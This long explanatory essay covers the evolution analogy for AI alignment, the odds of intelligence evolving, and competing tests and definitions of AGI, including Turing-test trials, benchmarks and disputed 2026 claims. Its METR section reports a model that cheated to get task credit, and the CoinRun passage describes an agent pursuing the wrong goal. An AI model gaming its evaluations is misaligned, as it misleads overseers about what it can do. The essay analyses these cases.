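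Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one event doesn't make evolution irrelevant to everything else. If a difference in causes were enough to dismiss an analogy, we would have to discard most analogies, since causes never match exactly. He is right in general, but an analogy is weaker evidence when the known causes differ, and Pope identifies a large difference.

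Others dispute whether human evolution is an example of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence greatly increased human fitness, and that we know of no species that died out because it became too clever to reproduce. There are now over eight billion people. However, a comment on *The evolution argument sucks* notes that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether this counts as success is open to interpretation.

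A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* objects that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time, and it works. But success on the training task doesn't show what a system will do when two goals that used to coincide require different actions. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

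This experiment supports Hubinger's conclusion without appealing to evolution. A training signal can't favour one of two goals that always earn the same reward, and neither can natural selection. Developers can address this by moving the coin during training, but nobody could expose our ancestors to supermarkets while they were evolving.

The comparison with genes and lifetimes fits meta-learning best. In DeepMind's search for a learning rule, the rule corresponds to the genes and each agent's training to a lifetime. Ordinary training of a language model is more like learning within one life, except that developers can copy the learner. In either case, evolution is a poor guide to how closely an AI's goals will follow its training signal, because AI training differs so much from evolution in the amount of feedback and the chances to correct mistakes.

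### Whether blind search is enough to produce intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who do have foresight, can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In one, engineers rerun something like evolution on computers. In the other, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will find some solution, perhaps by different means.

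They estimate the cost of a rerun from the number of neurons that evolution has tested. About $10^{19}$ insects with 100,000 neurons each make $10^{24}$ neurons, and they allow ten times as many for all animals together. Simulating a very simple neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would therefore need

$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

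calculations per second. With other neuron models they give a range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, though their own figures seem to put the lower end nearer $10^{34}$. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed $10^{16}$.

Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution by leaving out immune systems, avoiding mutations that are always lethal and setting tests that become harder gradually. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction might be a factor of $10^5$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{25}$, and that they know of no good way to estimate it. If the reduction is small enough, no foreseeable computer could complete the rerun.

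Both versions also assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Its success on Earth alone can't establish this, because even if intelligence evolved on only one living planet in $10^{1000}$, anyone asking how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*, and what follows from it depends on how we should reason about our own existence.

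According to the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some kind. If those observers are evolved intelligent beings, they all come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The *self-indication assumption* adds that we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten rather than one in a billion, there should be 100 million times as many such observers, so the odds of the one-in-ten theory relative to the other rise by the same factor.

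The second assumption nearly rules out extreme difficulty, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust it. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that there are infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. Those who reject the assumption have to look for evidence that the selection effect can't have produced.

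Abilities that evolved more than once provide some evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. Our existence requires intelligence to have evolved in our own ancestors, but not in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants all later evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. This suggests that once animals had nervous systems, evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to reach this level.

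In slides on the subject, Shulman gives two ways human intelligence could still have been hard to evolve. The step from a crow's intelligence to a human's might be the improbable one, or the worm-like ancestor might already have had a rare kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes show how the second could happen, since they evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Octopus intelligence might also work in a way that, like a chess program's, can't develop much further.

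We can't infer much from the absence of a second human-level species. The first to reach that level may prevent others from doing so, and humans have outlasted all their closest relatives.

Timing provides further evidence. Call an evolutionary step *hard* if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs $n$ hard steps in sequence, and it does appear before the planet's habitable time $T$ runs out, the chance that it appears by time $t$ is about

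$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

Earth is 4.54 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence requires seven hard (highly improbable) steps, about 22% of the planets where it evolves would have it as early as Earth did. If it requires 100, only about 4 in 10 billion would. Evolution may therefore have needed a few hard steps, but probably not hundreds. Hard steps should also be spread over billions of years, so more than one is very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

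A small number of hard steps can still make intelligence extremely rare, since one of them could be almost impossible. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that it probably is rare. Intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to appear. If it usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have arisen earlier, and it would be a coincidence if the time it typically takes matched the lifetime of a star. That leaves the possibility that it usually takes far longer than planets last.

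Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution gives moderate support to the view that engineers can create human-level AI, though they don't rule out that evolution succeeded by luck. If the hardest step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip it, but they would still have to solve any hard step in the design of brains.

Language models don't settle whether blind search is enough to produce intelligence. Their training calculates how to adjust each parameter instead of trying random changes, and they learn from text written by people whose intelligence had already evolved. Better evidence would be an artificial evolution experiment that began with random programs, used no human data and produced something as versatile as a crow.

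## How success would be recognised

Researchers would need a standard of versatility to show that artificial evolution had produced something as versatile as a crow. Companies that claim to have created artificial general intelligence (AGI) also need a standard. Several exist, but they measure such different things that a system can pass one and fail another.

### Turing's game, played in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the imitation game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages for up to five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would take the machine for the person half the time.

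| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like a laid-back, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who leaves out full stops and doesn't know much. With it, GPT-4.5 more than passed, because interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

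ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They usually recognised it as a machine, so they weren't just guessing. Some of those who mistook it for a human thought an AI would never be so rude.

A machine passes if interrogators can't reliably identify the person, which makes a small trial easier to pass than a large one. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games against the online participants. Jones and Bergen found that this was not significantly below 50%. Luck could easily explain the gap in so few games, but the same percentage in 1,000 games would have been a clear failure. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so this problem doesn't affect that result.

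Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the best signs that a witness was human was a lack of knowledge, so a machine could do better by hiding what it knew. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine is rather than directly measuring its intelligence. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A longer game with expert interrogators might have gone differently. The trial shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for a human stranger in a short chat, which is less than Turing hoped a pass would show.

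### Work, percentiles and mental tests

According to OpenAI's charter, an AGI would be highly autonomous and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The newspaper Business Standard points out that this requires both breadth and autonomy. It compares the definition with OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These results show progress in autonomy, but they don't measure what share of all paid work, including jobs such as nursing and bricklaying, Astra does better than people.

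The word "most" also needs a unit, such as hours or wages. Suppose an economy consists of 60 hours of care work at £15 an hour and 40 hours of programming at £60. A system that outperforms people only at programming covers 40% of the hours but 73% of the wages. If competition from the system then cuts the price of programming to £15 an hour, its share of the wages falls to 40%. On a definition based on wages, the system would count as AGI before the price fell but not afterwards, even though it could still do the same work.

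In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels instead of a single threshold. A system is *emerging* at a task if it performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, *competent* if it matches the median adult who has the relevant skill, *expert* if it reaches the 90th percentile of those adults, *virtuoso* if it reaches the 99th, and *superhuman* if it beats everyone. They rated AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of the time as general but only emerging.

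Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could combine such breadth with such high performance. Their objection would be fair if the requirement covered every computable task, but people manage a wide range of human tasks with finite brains. A more serious difficulty is that a competent AGI must be competent at most cognitive tasks, and the number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides them.

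DeepMind's later framework, from March 2026, lists ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. DeepMind proposed giving people and machines the same tasks for each faculty and reporting where a machine falls within the human range. This produces a profile of separate results, which need to be weighted only if someone wants to combine them into a single verdict.

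*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It awards up to ten points for each of ten abilities, taken from the hierarchy that psychologists use to describe human test scores. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
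| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Psychologists had established the structure in advance, so nobody can drop an awkward ability after seeing a system's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this as an advantage. But psychologists developed the structure for people, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it. They chose the equal weights and, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), left out six physical or sensory abilities.

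Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent. With equal weights, such a system could still score 90%. The total also depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the framework uses the arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

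The arithmetic mean is appropriate if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and the geometric mean if every ability is essential. Neither assumption fits memory very well, because an expert with amnesia can still do a great deal but couldn't hold most jobs.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-4 met some of these standards but not others. In an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, interrogators who each talked to only one witness judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, so it passed that version of Turing's test. But it scored only 27% on Hendrycks's scale and fell far short of outperforming people at most paid work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig nevertheless argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

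Astra's results are also mixed. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a typical person, at least with a harness that preserved its reasoning. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 61 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ranking fell on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Whether Astra looks like a large advance therefore depends on whether one cares more about learning unfamiliar games or helping with office work.

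These results don't contradict one another. They would only do so if AGI were a single property that all the tests measured.

### Whether behaviour can be enough

All of these standards rely on what a system does. In 1981 Ned Block argued that behaviour can't be enough, using his imaginary machine that looks up stored replies. It works like this:

1. Its programmers choose a length for the test, say an hour, and list every conversation that someone could type in that time.
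2. They keep only the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. During the test, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line.

The machine would pass the test without ever working anything out. All the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers who chose them. If two machines can behave identically and only one of them is intelligent, intelligence depends on more than behaviour.

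The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Claude Shannon estimated that each new letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information. If an interrogator types 300 characters during a test, there are about $2^{300}$, or $10^{90}$, likely texts she could type. The table would need a response for each one, but the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Block can accept this, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition. But the reply does show that passing the test can still be evidence of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a machine of realistic size can't store an answer to everything it might be asked, so if it keeps giving sensible answers, it must be producing them from something much more compact. That rules out Block's table but not a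 clever collection of shortcuts, so it matters how varied and demanding the questions are.

Under Chollet's definition, testers could still judge a system's intelligence by its behaviour, but observing it at a single moment would also not be enough. They would have to watch it learn and know what it started with.

Block's objection is stronger against benchmarks than against open conversation, because a table of answers to 500 published questions would fit on a floppy disk, while nobody can store replies to $10^{90}$ conversations.

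### What a score needs behind it

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes two ways a test can mislead. A system may look clever because it found a shortcut, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unconscious cues. It may also look stupid because it can't see the questions properly or doesn't know how the test works.

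The main defence against stored answers is to test a system on tasks it hasn't seen. But the tasks also have to be sound, as SWE-bench Verified shows. This benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and it advised developers to stop using the benchmark. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September.

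The two faults push scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems (16%) could reject a correct answer, so a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the solutions might score as little as 84%. A model that had memorised the original solutions could score higher, because it could reproduce answers that the faulty checks accept. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore be evidence of better memory rather than better programming.

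Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR gives models tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, $h$, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If $h$ is 8 hours and $k$ is 1, the model should complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

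In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated, getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating was scored as failure, about 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours when cheating was scored as success.

The formula shows how the estimates could be so far apart. With $k = 1$, they correspond to success rates of 41%, 82% and 94% on 16-hour tasks. These rates differ a lot, but the horizons differ far more, because METR has few very long tasks and has to extend the curve beyond them. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and doesn't regard its figures for Sol as robust.

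Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know how much honest work the model will do. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly. Scoring cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting marks, and Goodhart's law is a reason not to treat that as ability.

Reliability is a separate requirement. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours fails half of the tasks that take that long. On the same curve, its success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of 2.8 hours or less. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Dhar and colleagues describe how two systems can have the same overall score when one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones, and most employers would much rather have the first.

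Reported scores also depend on how many times someone ran the test. According to Live Science, an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave it 99.9%. After the launch, OpenAI lowered the published rate at which Astra makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0%, and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspect that such figures come from repeating tests with slightly different settings and keeping the best result. If scores vary by about 2 points from run to run, the best of 20 runs will be nearly 4 points above the average, even if the model hasn't improved.

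Finally, someone should try to make the system fail, as Jones and Bergen's most successful interrogators did and a fixed benchmark can't. Trick questions defeat people too, so testers should judge the system by how easily they find failures and whether those failures affect tasks that people need done.

### Whether any algorithm could certify AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that better testing can't completely solve the problem. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and limits on resources such as time and memory. To count as AGI, a system has to meet nine conditions, including ones for breadth, learning and robustness. The breadth condition, for example, requires a certain score on all but a fixed share of tasks.

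His first theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one set of task probabilities and not under another. He proves this by putting all the probability first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. This is the same as the weighting problem, with probabilities in place of weights.

He then claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the probabilities can remove a system's AGI status, but his proof doesn't support this. If a system is allowed to fail up to 5% of tasks and currently fails 1%, it would lose its status only if more than four percentage points of probability moved onto tasks it can't do. His theorem about robustness has a similar fault, because it treats any chance of a serious drop in performance as a violation, although his definition allows a fixed share of such drops.

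Majumdar's strongest claim is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result about computer programs. For any program $Q$, one can build a system that first runs $Q$ to the end and then behaves exactly like some known AGI. This system is an AGI if $Q$ finishes, but if $Q$ runs forever, the system never gets past running it and so is not an AGI. An algorithm that could always recognise AGI could therefore be used to decide whether $Q$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

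The argument has little force against practical tests, because they can set a time limit for every task. A tester can run the system until the limit and mark the task as failed if there is no answer. Majumdar's own definition includes such limits, so it is doubtful that Rice's theorem applies to it.

Testers also need only good evidence about one system, not an algorithm that is right about every possible program. If they draw 300 tasks at random from an agreed collection and the system completes all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in the collection. This doesn't cover tasks outside the collection, and it assumes the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

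Evidence can often count for or against a prediction of when AGI will arrive even if the prediction doesn't specify the tasks, because people often have a rough set in mind, such as the work that office staff do today. Such predictions are vague, but Majumdar's conclusion that they are "category errors" is too strong.

One of his theorems suggests a standard that doesn't depend on the probabilities. If we score a system relative to people, its average score is lowest when all the probability is on its worst task, so a system that matches people on that task matches them under any weighting. This standard is close to requiring dominance, and someone still has to list the tasks, but it is roughly what people mean when they say an AGI should do everything a person can.

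### The claims of 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They rely on three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes them, the lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier consists of gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the middle tier, and that the highest can't be a requirement because few humans reach it.

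They argue that this is how we judge intelligence in people, which is a reasonable starting point. But we can infer a lot about a person from an olympiad medal partly because human abilities are correlated. A machine's may not be, so it has to demonstrate more of them directly. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point using a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether a language model with a robot body could do that is a factual question, but whether it must do so to count as intelligent depends on how we define intelligence, since we don't call people unintelligent if they are paralysed.

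The argument intensified in September, when OpenAI released Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. It also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but a more capable model than Astra had produced it.

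Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, replied in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can test this prediction by comparing it with eight-year-olds. But if Walsh is right, Chen and colleagues could answer that people have odd weaknesses too. Walsh and Chen's team might then agree on every result and still disagree about whether to call Astra generally intelligent.

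In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that OpenAI's definition includes a judgement about which work is valuable. She doesn't think Astra is AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measure is stable enough to support that conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more definite standard. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In comments on Astra reposted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten.

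Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Forrester objects that Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, yet answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The point about superintelligence is fair, because hardly any well-educated adult will make a Nobel-calibre discovery. But Marcus had set the tasks almost a year before the Hendrycks definition appeared, so he didn't invent them in response to Astra. Even so, he has endorsed two standards, and the same system could meet one and fail the other.

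Others disagree about what "general" should mean. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. For him, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. The AI researcher Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less than the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas is asking what a model can attempt and Bach is asking how efficiently it learned, so they could agree completely about how it was trained and what it can do. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, uses Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. Experts could test this factual claim by comparing its ideas with people's without knowing which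 were which, although they would first have to agree on what counts as creative.

By November the debate had shifted to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk responded two days later that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* noted that Alpöge's proof was still unverified.

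LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Common Dreams explains superintelligence as surpassing the best humans in virtually every field. By that definition, LeCun's example counts against the claim even if the proof is correct. If the term instead means doing something that no human has managed, a correct proof might be enough. Mathematicians can settle whether the proof is correct, and the record of Claude's exchanges with Alpöge could help to establish how much of it was Claude's work.
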